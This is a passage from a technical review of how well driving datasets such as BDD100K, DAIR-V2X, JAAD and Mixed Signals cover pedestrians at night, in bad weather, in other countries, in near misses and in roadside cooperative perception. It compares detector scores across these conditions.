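The effects of rain and snow are less uniform. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hnewa and Radha, 2020) points to drops on the windscreen, moving wipers, splashes, and reflections from the wet road. Detection suffers less for vehicles than for pedestrians because vehicles fill more of the image, so more of their outline stays visible.

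| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Noise, blur, low contrast | Little effect | Little effect |
| Glare | Washed-out areas, people reduced to silhouettes | Little effect unless the sun shines into the sensor | Little effect from headlights |
| Rain | Streaks, drops on the glass, reflections | Weaker returns, false points from drops | Wet clothing cools, which lowers contrast |
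| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Weaker returns, false points from fog | Helps in light fog, much less in dense fog |
| Snow | Flakes hide parts of the body, and the background turns white | False points from flakes | Thick clothing hides body heat, though the background is cold |

According to the sensor review in *ObsDriveBench* (2026), radar works better in bad weather but captures only a coarse shape. No single sensor is best in every respect, so some datasets for bad conditions include data from several.

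### What BDD100K's tags record

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* breaks down BDD100K's 79,863 publicly labeled images by weather and time-of-day tags, and the table combines the training and validation counts.

| Weather tag | Day | Night | Dawn or dusk | All images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 14,218 | 26,158 | 2,311 | 42,690 | 53.5% |
| Overcast | 8,590 | 90 | 1,329 | 10,009 | 12.5% |
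| Partly cloudy | 4,900 | 54 | 665 | 5,619 | 7.0% |
| Snowy | 3,284 | 2,522 | 510 | 6,318 | 7.9% |
| Rainy | 2,918 | 2,494 | 383 | 5,808 | 7.3% |
| Foggy | 53 | 74 | 16 | 143 | 0.2% |
| Undefined | 8,023 | 508 | 591 | 9,276 | 11.6% |
| Total | 41,986 | 31,900 | 5,805 | 79,863 | 100% |

Night makes up 40% of the images, and rain and snow each appear in several thousand. Fog appears in 143, of which 13 are in the validation set. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left fog out of its BDD100K tests because 13 images could not give representative results. At the dataset's average of 1.2 people per image, those 13 would show about 16 people. By the formula used earlier for wheelchair users, a detector that found all 16 could still have a true miss rate of 17%. The totals for all images include 172 with no time-of-day label.

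Glare has no tag. The tags don't record severity, so drizzle and a downpour both count as "rainy". Annotators tagged 26,158 night images as clear and only 144 as cloudy. They can seldom see clouds in a dark sky, so "clear" at night probably means only that they saw no rain, snow or fog.

Some tags are wrong. Hnewa and Radha found several "rainy" images that show dry weather, and had to pick their rain images by hand. Yu and colleagues trained a baseline classifier to predict the weather and scene tags from the images, and its average accuracy was only around 50% to 60%. Mistaken tags could lower that figure, but so could vague categories, because even a careful person might struggle to tell "partly cloudy" from "overcast". In a newer weather dataset, described in *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), three annotators judged each of the 503,875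 images, and the majority answer became the label. The dataset also records weather intensity.

Counting images overstates how well BDD100K covers pedestrians at night. These are the average numbers of labelled people, including riders, in each image:

| Scene | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| City street | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Residential | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Highway | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Across these three kinds of scene, 43% of the images were taken at night, but they contain only 22% of the people. The official validation set has 279 images of residential streets at night, which contain only 55 people in total.

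On city streets, the number of labelled people per image is 65% lower at night than by day, either because fewer people were out or because annotators overlooked some of them in the dark. Annotators are less likely to overlook people who appear large, but the number of people more than 64 pixels tall also falls by 59%, from about 1.07 per image to 0.43. Emptier streets are therefore probably the main reason, although annotators may have missed some smaller figures.

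Yu, Luo and colleagues give far less detail for DAIR-V2X. They mention "diverse weather and lighting variations" but give no counts for any condition and no separate benchmark scores for night or rain. Someone who wanted a night-time pedestrian score would first have to sort the recordings by eye, which is tedious but feasible, since the dataset consists of about 600 scenes and segments.

### Does adding night images close the gap?

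BDD100K has enough night images for a controlled experiment. Yu and colleagues trained the Faster R-CNN detector three times, using 30,000 images each time. The first set contained only daytime images, the second contained only images from other times, and the third was a random mix.

| Training images | AP on daytime images | AP on all other images |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Non-daytime | 25.9 | 25.3 |
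| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The daytime model scores 7 points lower on non-daytime images than on daytime ones. Training with non-daytime images closes only part of this gap, which suggests that missing night data doesn't cause all of it. The random mix raises the non-daytime score by 2.4 points, and training only on non-daytime images raises it by 1.7. The best non-daytime score is still 4.6 points below the best daytime score.

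By a rough estimate, darkness and the gap in training data each seem to cause about half of the daytime model's drop on non-daytime images. That model scores 7.0 points higher on daytime images than on others. The non-daytime model also scores higher on daytime images, by 0.6 points, even though they are the unfamiliar ones for it. If unfamiliarity lowers both models' scores equally, the difficulty of non-daytime images accounts for 3.8 points of the drop, the average of the two gaps, and unfamiliarity accounts for the other 3.2.

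That estimate averages all ten object classes, and pedestrians could differ. Unlike a car, a person in a dark coat has no lights or reflectors at night, so difficulty may matter more for people. At BDD100K's usual rates, a training set of 30,000 daytime images would also show about 57,000 people, compared with about 22,000 in 30,000 night images. A night-trained model therefore has fewer pedestrians to learn from, and extra night images of people might help more than this experiment suggests.

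The size of the training set was also fixed, so every night image in the mix replaced a daytime one. That may be why the mix lost 1.1 points by day. A developer who adds night images to an existing collection wouldn't have to remove daytime ones.

In the same experiment with city and non-city images, the city-trained model beat the non-city model on both types. On city images, it scored 29.5, compared with 24.9 for the non-city model. A model trained on a random mix scored 28.7 on city images and 26.6 on non-city images. Its non-city score was only 0.1 points higher than the city-trained model's, so unfamiliar surroundings seem to matter much less than unfamiliar light.

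### How much does real rain matter?

Rain appears to matter less than darkness in BDD100K, at least for vehicles. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* compares the behaviour of a small detector, YOLOv10-Nano, in each condition with its behaviour on clear days. It measures the difference as a distance that combines changes in recall, false alarms and precision over all confidence thresholds. This distance ranges from 1.77 to 2.36 for clear, rainy and snowy nights, but only from 0.41 to 0.50 for overcast, rainy and snowy days. Two samples from the same condition can differ by up to 0.44, so the daytime differences are close to noise. The distance for fog is 1.53, but about half of the foggy images were taken at night, and there are too few foggy images overall to draw a conclusion.

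Wrong weather tags or light drizzle would make rain look harmless in that comparison. Hnewa and Radha avoided the tagging problem by selecting the rainy images themselves. They trained two detectors on clear images and tested them on clear and rainy sets, each with about 2,400 labelled pedestrians.

| Test | Faster R-CNN, pedestrians | Faster R-CNN, vehicles | YOLOv3, pedestrians | YOLOv3, vehicles |
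|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 41.0 | 72.6 | 37.1 | 76.6 |
| Rain | 32.6 | 67.8 | 32.1 | 74.2 |
| Rain, after the best rain-removal software | 29.3 | 67.0 | 30.2 | 73.1 |

Faster R-CNN lost 8.4 points of AP on pedestrians in rain, a fifth of its original score, but only 7% of its original score on vehicles. Results for vehicles are therefore a poor guide to results for pedestrians. However, the two sets show different streets, so some of the loss may come from the scenes rather than the rain.

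Software that removes rain from images made detection worse. Hnewa and Radha attribute this to smoothing, which erases the edges that a detector relies on. Two other methods, which used unlabelled rainy images, helped a little. One trained Faster R-CNN to ignore the differences between clear and rainy images, which recovered 2.3 of the 8.4 points it had lost. The other converted clear training images into rainy-looking ones, which recovered 2.1 of the 5.1 points that YOLOv3 had lost. Hnewa and Radha had too few labelled rainy images to test the more direct remedy of training on real rain, so it is still unclear how much of the loss comes from missing data.

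On a test track, the scene can stay the same while conditions change. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drove a car towards a dummy pedestrian on the Virginia Smart Roads, where towers produce artificial rain. They ran five detectors without extra training and measured how far away each could reliably detect the dummy. A detection's score was its IoU multiplied by its confidence, and the reliable distance was the furthest point at which that score was likely to exceed a threshold. They averaged this distance over many thresholds, some strict, so the results are useful for comparing conditions but don't show how far away a detector first detects someone.

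| Condition | Average of the five detectors | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 22 m | 14–27 m |
| Rainy day | 19 m | 8–35 m |
| Rainy night | 12 m | 5–24 m |
| Rainy night with streetlights | 7 m | 3–14 m |

Daytime rain shortened the distance for four of the five detectors, but GLIP's improved from 27 to 35 metres. Adding darkness to rain shortened it for four of the five. The study included no dry night, so it can't isolate the effect of darkness.

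Surprisingly, all five detectors did worse on the dummy with the streetlights on, while four of the five did better on a parked car. Reflections from the wet road or light from behind the dummy might explain this, but Jiang and colleagues did not test either explanation. The pedestrian results also come from one dummy in one place, and it wore a plastic poncho that had made it easier to see in pilot tests. The main text gives the rain rate as 64 millimetres an hour, but the supplement gives 20 and 40. Even 20 is heavy rain, so drizzle would probably have a smaller effect.

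### Datasets made for bad conditions

Because general datasets contain so little fog, several groups have recorded bad weather on purpose. *FogDrive* (2026) compares the main collections, and *SUSTechGAN* (2024) breaks down ACDC, a set of street images from four adverse conditions. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a small new dataset from a research car called X-CAR.

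| Dataset | Conditions | Sensors | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog | Natural fog and snow | Colour, near-infrared and thermal cameras, lidar, radar | About 10,000 km and 100,000 annotations |
| CADC | Snow | Cameras and lidar | 7,000 frames |
| ACDC | Fog, night, rain, snow | Camera | 1,000 fog, 1,006 night, 1,000 rain and 1,000 snow images |
| X-CAR dataset | Fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light, no light | Five cameras | 25 combinations of route and condition |
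| SensorRainFall (Jiang and colleagues) | Artificial rain by day and night | Camera, lidar, radar | 1,231 images, one dummy pedestrian |

Seeing Through Fog has the widest range of sensors. Its "gated" near-infrared camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back, which cuts out much of the light that nearby fog reflects. It also has a thermal camera, which most driving datasets lack. Huang, Berrio and colleagues cite a survey of pedestrian detection in low light that emphasizes combining thermal and ordinary images. Neither BDD100K nor DAIR-V2X can be used to train that method.

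ACDC pairs its adverse images with clear ones of the same places, which makes it easier to separate the effect of weather from that of the scene. Its 1,000 fog images are about seven times as many as BDD100K has, but that is still few for this field. X-CAR is the only dataset in the table that treats direct sunlight as a separate condition. It covers campus, highway, residential and rural routes under each of its six conditions, with one well-lit campus scenario for comparison.

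These sizes are given in frames, kilometres or annotations of every class, not in pedestrians. The difference matters more in bad weather. Mohamed and Huang note that fog tends to keep both vehicles and pedestrians off the streets, so a foggy frame usually contains fewer objects than a clear one. Doubling a dataset's fog recordings could therefore add few pedestrians.

### Real and simulated weather

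Fog is also rare and hard to predict, so many researchers create it artificially. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) describes three ways to do this, which are filling a real scene with fog from a machine, adding computed fog to clear photographs, and rendering both the scene and the fog in a simulator. It warns that fully simulated data can't replace real recordings where safety is at stake. SHIFT, a simulated dataset, has more than 2.5 million frames, hundreds of times as many as ACDC.

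Computed fog lets researchers show the same street with the same people at several fog densities, so any change in a detector's score must come from the fog. This isn't possible with real recordings, because nobody can set the weather. But computed fog leaves out much of what accompanies real fog. A foggy picture made from a sunny one may keep its sharp shadows, and it still has the same number of people on the pavement.

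Mohamed and Huang tested how well training on synthetic fog carries over to real fog. They added fog to 270,000 images from the Waymo Open Dataset, trained detectors on them, and then continued training on real foggy images. With the usual training settings, the synthetic stage made the detectors worse, because they retained patterns learned from the artificial images. A tenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, reduced this problem. The best detector then scored 1.2 points higher in mean AP than one trained on real fog alone.

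The gain of 1.2 points is small for 270,000 images, although people preferred these images to those from an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. Fog images can evidently look convincing to people without helping a detector much in real fog. A training set with mixed fog densities matched one with a single density while using 25% fewer images. The 1.2 points are an average over classes, so the gain for pedestrians may be larger or smaller.

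Hnewa and Radha chose not to test on simulated rain because, in their experience, most simulators do not reproduce what a moving car's camera records. They also attribute part of the failure of rain-removal software to its training, which mostly used artificial rain over static scenes.

Simulated and real fog also differ in their labels. In simulated fog, the boxes come from the original clear image, so they include people whom the fog has made almost invisible. In real fog, an annotator working from the camera image can box only the people who are still visible. Missing a completely hidden pedestrian therefore lowers a detector's score only in simulated fog. Scores from real fog leave out the pedestrians in most danger and can look better than they should.

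## Which places, movements and dangerous events are missing?

A detector may do badly in a city unlike those in its training data. BDD100K shows only American roads. DAIR-V2X covers 28 intersections in one Beijing test area, so even a junction elsewhere in Beijing may differ from those in the dataset. The boxes in both datasets mark where people are, but not whether they are about to step into the road. Neither dataset was designed to record collisions or near misses.

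### From one country to another

Yu and colleagues trained the same segmentation model separately on BDD100K and on Cityscapes, which comes mainly from German cities. Each trained model did much worse on the other dataset, which they call a "dramatic domain shift". The Cityscapes model labelled parts of the American sky as buildings and did not recognise American traffic signs. Yu and colleagues illustrate the drop with pictures but give no scores, and none of the errors they describe involves a pedestrian.

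The Cityscapes model also mislabelled the bottom of the American images, apparently because the bonnet of the Cityscapes car appears there in its training images. This error had little to do with the country. Two datasets usually differ in their cameras and labelling rules as well as their streets, so a test across datasets measures the combined effect of all these differences.

Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) found in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* that leading pedestrian detectors did well on the dataset they were trained on and poorly on others. A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond* (2022), covers more detectors. The table shows log-average miss rates on the "reasonable" subset, where lower is better.

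| Detector | Tested on CityPersons: trained on CityPersons | Tested on CityPersons: trained on Caltech | Tested on Caltech: trained on Caltech | Tested on Caltech: trained on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 12.0 | 47.3 | 6.1 | 17.8 |
| CSP | 11.0 | 43.7 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 41.4 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2 | 36.5 | 6.2 | 8.8 |

Every detector did worse on a dataset it wasn't trained on, but the drop was far larger going from Caltech to CityPersons than the reverse. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate on CityPersons more than tripled when it was trained on Caltech instead, while its miss rate on Caltech rose by less than 50% when it was trained on CityPersons instead. Place alone can't explain the difference, because both cases involve the same change between Los Angeles and mostly German cities. A better explanation is that Caltech's training set shows less than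 a tenth as many different people as the CityPersons training set.

Results within Europe support this. CityPersons and EuroCity Persons both show European streets filmed with similar cameras, yet Cascade R-CNN's miss rate on EuroCity Persons was 17.4 after training on CityPersons, compared with 6.9 after training on EuroCity Persons itself. In the other direction, a detector trained on EuroCity Persons, which has about ten times as many labelled people, had a miss rate of 10.9 on CityPersons, slightly better than the 11.2 of one trained on CityPersons.

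A detector trained on enough varied data can outperform one trained on local data. A Cascade R-CNN trained first on Wider Pedestrian, a collection of 90,000 surveillance and driving images, and then on EuroCity Persons had a miss rate of 2.5 on Caltech, compared with 6.2 for the version trained on Caltech. Its miss rate was also lower for heavily occluded people (31.0 compared with 55.3) but higher for small pedestrians (9.9 compared with 7.4), so the version trained on Caltech was still better at finding distant people in Los Angeles.

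Detector design matters too. On CityPersons, a version of Faster R-CNN tuned for pedestrians beat the plain version, 15.4 to 24.1 (lower is better). When both were trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, the plain version won, 17.6 to 21.1. Some of what looks like a gap in the data may therefore come from tuning a detector to one benchmark. Tuning does not always hurt, because the tuned version kept its lead when trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons.

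### Streets with mixed traffic

American and European benchmarks cover few of the roads in low- and middle-income countries, where 92% of road deaths occur, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Huang and colleagues. On many streets in these countries, pedestrians share the carriageway with motorcycles, carts and animals, and there may be no pavement or marked crossing.

*IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) contains 10,004 finely labelled images from 182 drives on Indian roads. Labelling them required new classes, including one for drivable ground beside the road. Leading segmentation models were much less accurate on these images than on Cityscapes.

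Bhargava (2019), in *On Generalizing Detection Models for Unconstrained Environments*, tested how much of what a detector learned from BDD100K was useful in India. Retraining only the final part of the network on Indian images gave a mean AP of 24.3. Retraining more of the network raised this to 25.9 but lowered the score on BDD100K from 45.7 to 43.3. A detector trained on the Indian images without BDD100K scored 31.6. American data was evidently a poor substitute for local data here, though the amount of training may also have differed. These scores are averages over all classes, so the loss for pedestrians could be larger or smaller.

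A newer Indian dataset, *DAVE* (Wang, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, 2024), has many more labels, with 13 million boxes in 1,231 one-minute dashcam clips. Wang and colleagues report that vulnerable road users make up 41% of the labelled objects, compared with 23% in Waymo's data. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because DAVE's count includes animals and motorised tricycles, while Waymo's covers only pedestrians and cyclists. They also found that existing models scored lower on DAVE than on other datasets. But for detection they compared DAVE with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of Indian streets.

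Pedestrians can differ between two parts of the same dataset. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) presents software that describes in words how two sets of images differ. The researchers used it to compare nuImages pictures of pedestrians in Singapore's Queenstown and Boston's Seaport, and confirmed all eight of its top-ranked descriptions from labels or public statistics. This shows that pedestrians and their surroundings look different in the two cities, but it doesn't show that a detector trained in Boston would miss people in Singapore.

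### Will the person cross?

A car that has detected someone at the kerb still has to decide whether to slow down. Datasets for this task also label whether each person crosses. A model typically uses about half a second of observation to predict whether someone will start to cross one or two seconds later.

The two standard datasets are JAAD and PIE. JAAD has 346 short clips and focuses on people about to cross. PIE has six hours of continuous video and covers everyone close enough to the road, whether or not they want to cross. Both have labels for actions such as walking, standing and looking at the car. The counts below come from *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022).

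| Dataset | Pedestrians | Of whom cross |
|---|---|---|
| JAAD, people with behaviour labels | 648 | 402 (62%) |
| JAAD, everyone visible | 2,580 | 490 (19%) |
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 (28%) |

These are small numbers for training a neural network. The share of pedestrians who cross also depends heavily on whom the makers included. A model trained on the first group would learn to predict that most people near a road are about to cross it.

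Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven prediction models on each dataset and tested them on the others. All eleven did worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse, and some did worse than random guessing based on how many people cross. The researchers also averaged the predictions of three versions of each model, one trained on each group in the table. The best AUC on JAAD's behaviour group was only 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who crosses than to one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The datasets also differ in how large pedestrians appear, and the researchers didn't separate the effect of size from that of behaviour.

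Both datasets come from streets with signals and marked crossings. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) covers streets without them, using footage selected from more than 100 hours of driving in a dense South Asian city. The dataset has labels for about 5,000 pedestrians, including details such as jaywalking, hand gestures, phone use, and whether the person and the car reacted to each other.

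| Model | JAAD | PIE | IDD-PeD | IDD-PeD, day | IDD-PeD, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| SF-GRU | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| PCPA | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

IDD-PeD has its own training set, so the lower scores probably mean that its crossings are harder to predict, not that the models were unprepared for them. One reason is that people start to cross, pause, and change direction as gaps in traffic open and close, which traffic researchers call rolling behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian gives up because the car doesn't yield. The label "not crossing" then depends as much on the driver as on the pedestrian's intention.

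Predictions of where people would walk were also worse when the person and the car reacted to each other. The squared error of SGNet, a model that works from bounding boxes, was 581 in these cases and 227 in the rest. Part of the difference may be because these people tend to be close to the camera, which raises errors measured in pixels.

SGNet's error was slightly lower at night (301) than by day (330). But human annotators had drawn the boxes it used, so the test left out finding the person, which is the step that darkness makes hardest.

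### Crossing in the dark

JAAD has only three night clips, and PIE has none. Takken and You (2026) therefore built *NightSteps* entirely from night footage. They filmed for an hour in central Amsterdam and added YouTube dashcam videos from Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. From nearly seven hours of video they kept about 70 minutes in which pedestrians were clearly visible. YOLOv8, a standard detector, then found and tracked the pedestrians, and one person labelled by hand whether each pedestrian crossed.

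The resulting dataset has 244 labelled pedestrians. Of these, 61 cross and only 17 are from Amsterdam. Takken and You intend the dataset for testing models because it is too small for training them.

NightSteps showed 115 two-second clips to two general-purpose AI models, both since superseded, and to five people with driving licences. Each clip ended just before the pedestrian did or did not cross. NightSteps did not test any crossing model trained on daytime data, so it doesn't yet show how much accuracy such a model loses after dark.

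| Who predicted | Correct, of 115 | Crossings predicted, of 32 | False predictions of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 (60%) | 17 | 31 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 91 (79%) | 21 | 13 |
| Five people, on average | 101 (88%) | 27 | 9 |

Always answering "not crossing" would have been right for 83 of the 115 clips (72%). Gemini did worse than that, and ChatGPT was only eight clips better. Without matching daytime clips, we can't tell how much of this was due to darkness, but some errors clearly had other causes. In Madrid, everyone wrongly expected a pedestrian waiting at the kerb to stay there, because the clip didn't show that the traffic light was about to change. In Buenos Aires, a pedestrian hurried out from behind a large object and stopped at the last moment. Both AI models predicted this correctly, but all five people got it wrong.

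NightSteps also leaves out the pedestrians who are hardest to detect. Takken and You removed footage without clearly visible pedestrians, and anyone YOLOv8 failed to detect has no track to label. A crossing model could therefore score perfectly on NightSteps and still not help a person in dark clothes whom the detector missed.

For now, the day and night scores on IDD-PeD are better evidence. Models scored 9 to 14 points lower at night than by day, and at night I3D did barely better than guessing. These models were trained on both day and night footage, so a model trained only on daytime footage might lose more.

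### Collisions and near misses

Crashes are rare, so even a large sample of ordinary driving contains few of them. BDD100K's annotators labelled the same moment in every clip, so a labelled near miss is very unlikely. The DAIR-V2X team picked its cooperative scenes by hand. People looking for representative traffic have little reason to choose a near miss, and they may not notice a brief one.

Researchers have therefore collected crash videos separately, many of them from YouTube. Some of these crashes don't involve the car with the camera, so *BADAS* (2025), a paper on collision prediction, re-annotates several older datasets to separate them from the filming car's own crashes. The resulting test for one dataset, DAD, has just 13 crashes involving the filming car. Pedestrians are also scarce. Wang and colleagues found that people on foot, bicycles and motorcycles make up 13% of the 170,739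 labelled objects in DoTA, a collection of traffic incidents from YouTube.

Nexar, the dashcam company that supplied BDD100K's footage, has released its own crash dataset. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes 1,500 clips of about 40 seconds each, of which 400 show collisions, 350 show near misses and 750 show normal driving. The cameras saved a video whenever their motion sensors registered hard braking or sudden acceleration, and annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these videos. Ten people marked when each event happened and the earliest moment an attentive driver could have seen it coming. The two were 1.6 seconds apart on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres.

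The dataset contains no collisions or near-collisions with pedestrians, because Moura and colleagues rejected events involving pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. An event qualified only if it involved cars or trucks and the impact was, or would have been, at the front of the filming car. People may appear in the background. The dataset is still used, for example in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026), but a good score on it is no evidence that a model can anticipate hitting a pedestrian.

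Even without that rule, the motion trigger would capture some kinds of event more often than others. If a driver never notices a pedestrian who jumps back onto the kerb, the car doesn't brake and the camera may save nothing. Yet an automatic warning would be most useful in this kind of near miss.

Nexar's later work does include pedestrians. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) ran the company's first collision predictor, BADAS-1.0, over millions of unlabelled drives, and annotators checked the clips it rated as risky. They also searched Nexar's map-based archive for rare situations such as animals on the road and snow. Together, these methods increased the number of labelled training videos from 40,000 to 178,500. The new test set has 888 clips in ten groups, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

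| Test group | Warned before the event, BADAS-1.0 | Warned before the event, BADAS-2.0 | Average warning time, BADAS-1.0 | Average warning time, BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 94.9% | 93.7% | 1.68 s | 1.32 s |
| Cyclist | 93.3% | 93.3% | 1.33 s | 1.16 s |
| Motorcyclist | 92.0% | 96.0% | 1.62 s | 1.41 s |
| Animal | 66.1% | 78.9% | 0.63 s | 0.84 s |

With the extra data, BADAS-2.0 did much better on animals than the old model, but it warned of no more pedestrian events. The percentages are consistent with a group of 79 pedestrian events, in which case the two models differ by one event. The F1 score for pedestrians, which combines precision and recall, still rose from 0.929 to 0.981, probably because BADAS-2.0 raised fewer false alarms.

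BADAS-2.0 warned about pedestrians 0.36 seconds later on average than BADAS-1.0, a difference of 5 metres at 50 km/h. It also warns later on average than its two smaller versions, which Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute to its catching more events that develop late. That is unlikely to explain the later pedestrian warnings, since BADAS-2.0 caught no more of those events than BADAS-1.0. A model that requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm would produce this pattern.

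The way Nexar found the clips may also partly explain the high pedestrian scores. BADAS-1.0 helped select the test events, so pedestrians it failed to identify as at risk were less likely to be included.

Other datasets focus on pedestrians. *When language and vision meet road safety* (2025) recommends Toyota's Woven Traffic Safety dataset, which shows each event from several viewpoints and describes in detail how the pedestrian and the vehicle interact. Crashes can also be simulated without hurting anyone, but simulated data can have the same gap as real data. According to *CarlaNCAP* (2025), DeepAccident's 57,000 simulated frames include vulnerable road users, but none of these road users is involved in a collision. CarlaNCAP instead recreates the scenarios that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, uses to test automatic braking for pedestrians and other vulnerable road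 users.

A pedestrian detector may not need crash footage. Two seconds before an impact, the person usually looks like any other pedestrian, so a detector trained on ordinary streets may find them just as well. Crash footage is more useful for models that predict crossings or collisions, because they have to learn which movements come before an accident. Most crash datasets have labels for the event and its timing rather than a box around each person, so they are also better suited to training those models.

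## Does sharing roadside data help a car detect pedestrians?

Sharing roadside data usually helps a car detect pedestrians. A main reason for putting sensors on poles is to detect someone stepping out from behind a parked van, which ordinary driving footage rarely includes. But the evidence comes from a handful of junctions, and some sharing methods that work well for vehicles make pedestrian detection worse.

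### Most cooperative benchmarks don't score pedestrians

Much of the research on cooperative perception uses datasets that don't label people. OPV2V, V2XSet and V2X-Sim, all made in the CARLA driving simulator, have no class for any vulnerable road user, according to a comparison in *Mixed Signals*. *V2V4Real* (Xu, 2023) has 20,000 lidar frames recorded on 410 kilometres of American roads, but all five of its classes are vehicles.

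DAIR-V2X labels pedestrians, but neither the original cooperative results nor the later ones from AIR-THU include a separate score for them. *ViCo3D*, from July 2026, also reports a single average precision (AP) on DAIR-V2X. Its detector scored 82.8 with roadside data and 69.8 without it.

*ViCo3D*'s score on DAIR-V2X is probably for vehicles, because it is far above any pedestrian score in the original DAIR-V2X paper, and the other dataset in *ViCo3D*'s tests, V2XSet, has no pedestrians. The detector also sorts lidar points into cells 40 centimetres wide, so a person covers only two or three cells, compared with about 50 for a car.

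Newer real-world datasets do test pedestrian detection. V2X-Real, from 2024, combines data from two cars and roadside sensors at one American intersection. It has 1.2 million bounding boxes, with more pedestrians than cars. Its benchmark tests detection of pedestrians, but not of the cyclists, motorcyclists and scooter riders that the dataset also labels. *UrbanIng-V2X* (Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues, 2025) covers three German intersections, and *CoInfra* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers a Canadian roundabout.

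| Dataset | Where | Labels pedestrians | Scores them in cooperative tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V, V2XSet, V2X-Sim | Simulator | No | No |
| V2V4Real | US roads | No | No |
| DAIR-V2X | 28 intersections in Beijing | Yes | No separate score |
| V2X-Real | One US intersection | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed Signals | One intersection in Sydney | Yes | Yes |
| UrbanIng-V2X | Three intersections in Ingolstadt | Yes | Yes |
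| CoInfra | One roundabout in Waterloo, Ontario | Yes | Together with cyclists |

DAIR-V2X covers 28 intersections, while the four datasets with pedestrian scores cover six sites between them.

### One junction in Sydney

For Mixed Signals, three cars drove repeatedly through a junction during two hours of rush-hour traffic, while two lidars recorded from a pole beside the road. The dataset has no camera images. Pedestrians and people on bicycles, motorcycles and scooters make up half of its 240,600 boxes.

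In the main test, all three cars and the pole share data. The table shows AP and the average size of the message each participant sends. The methods listed between early and late fusion all exchange features, except Laly fusion, a recent method that needs as little data as late fusion.

| Method | Vehicles, IoU 0.5 | Pedestrians, IoU 0.3 | Pedestrians, IoU 0.5 | Message size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
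| No sharing | 17 | 25 | 21 | 0 |
| Early fusion | 71 | 69 | 61 | 7.79 |
| Attentive fusion | 71 | 68 | 59 | 5.26 |
| V2VNet | 72 | 42 | 32 | 4.19 |
| F-Cooper | 78 | 70 | 40 | 15.31 |
| V2X-ViT | 85 | 75 | 54 | 19.36 |
| V2VAM | 84 | 67 | 48 | 16.78 |
| where2comm | 77 | 36 | 16 | 16.78 |
| Laly fusion | 61 | 69 | 62 | 0.11 |
| Late fusion | 59 | 53 | 44 | 0.11 |

Early fusion raised pedestrian AP from 21 without sharing to 61. Where2comm lowered it to 16, even though it raised vehicle AP from 17 to 77. A developer who chose a method by its vehicle score would pick V2X-ViT, but laly fusion has the highest pedestrian score at an IoU of 0.5, despite having one of the lowest vehicle scores. Its messages are also about one-seventieth the size of those in early fusion.

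The score without sharing is low partly because it is measured against labels that, as in DAIR-V2X, include people a lone detector could not have seen. Here, the labels include everyone who reflected at least five laser points to any of the lidars. The score of 21 therefore doesn't mean that a lone detector finds only a fifth of the pedestrians in its own view.

A separate test is closer to the question of what a roadside unit does for a single car. Each car shares data only with the pole, and the roadside detector stays fixed, as if another company had supplied it. These are the pedestrian scores at an IoU of 0.5:

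| Car | Car alone | Pole alone | Late fusion | Attentive fusion | V2VNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicle 1 | 30 | 22 | 41 | 45 | 21 |
| Electric vehicle 2 | 5 | 23 | 31 | 27 | 18 |
| Urban vehicle | 44 | 22 | 57 | 50 | 27 |

Late fusion raised every car's pedestrian score by 11 to 26 points. V2VNet lowered the urban vehicle's pedestrian score by 17 points but raised its score for detecting vehicles from 30 to 63. The electric vehicles' lidars tilt downwards and can't cover the area behind the car, which helps explain why the urban vehicle did better without shared data. The two electric vehicles had the same sensors, so their scores may have differed because they met different traffic or took different paths through the junction.

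The pole's lidars were 2.5 metres above the ground, about as high as a van's roof, so the benefit probably came mostly from viewing the scene from a different angle rather than from higher up. A higher pole might help more, but these results can't show that. The test set is small, with four scenes from the same junction as the training data.

### Why a small position error matters more for a person

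To use roadside data, a car has to know exactly where it is relative to the pole. If it is slightly wrong, every roadside detection lands in the wrong place. For a box of width *w* that shifts sideways by a distance *s*:

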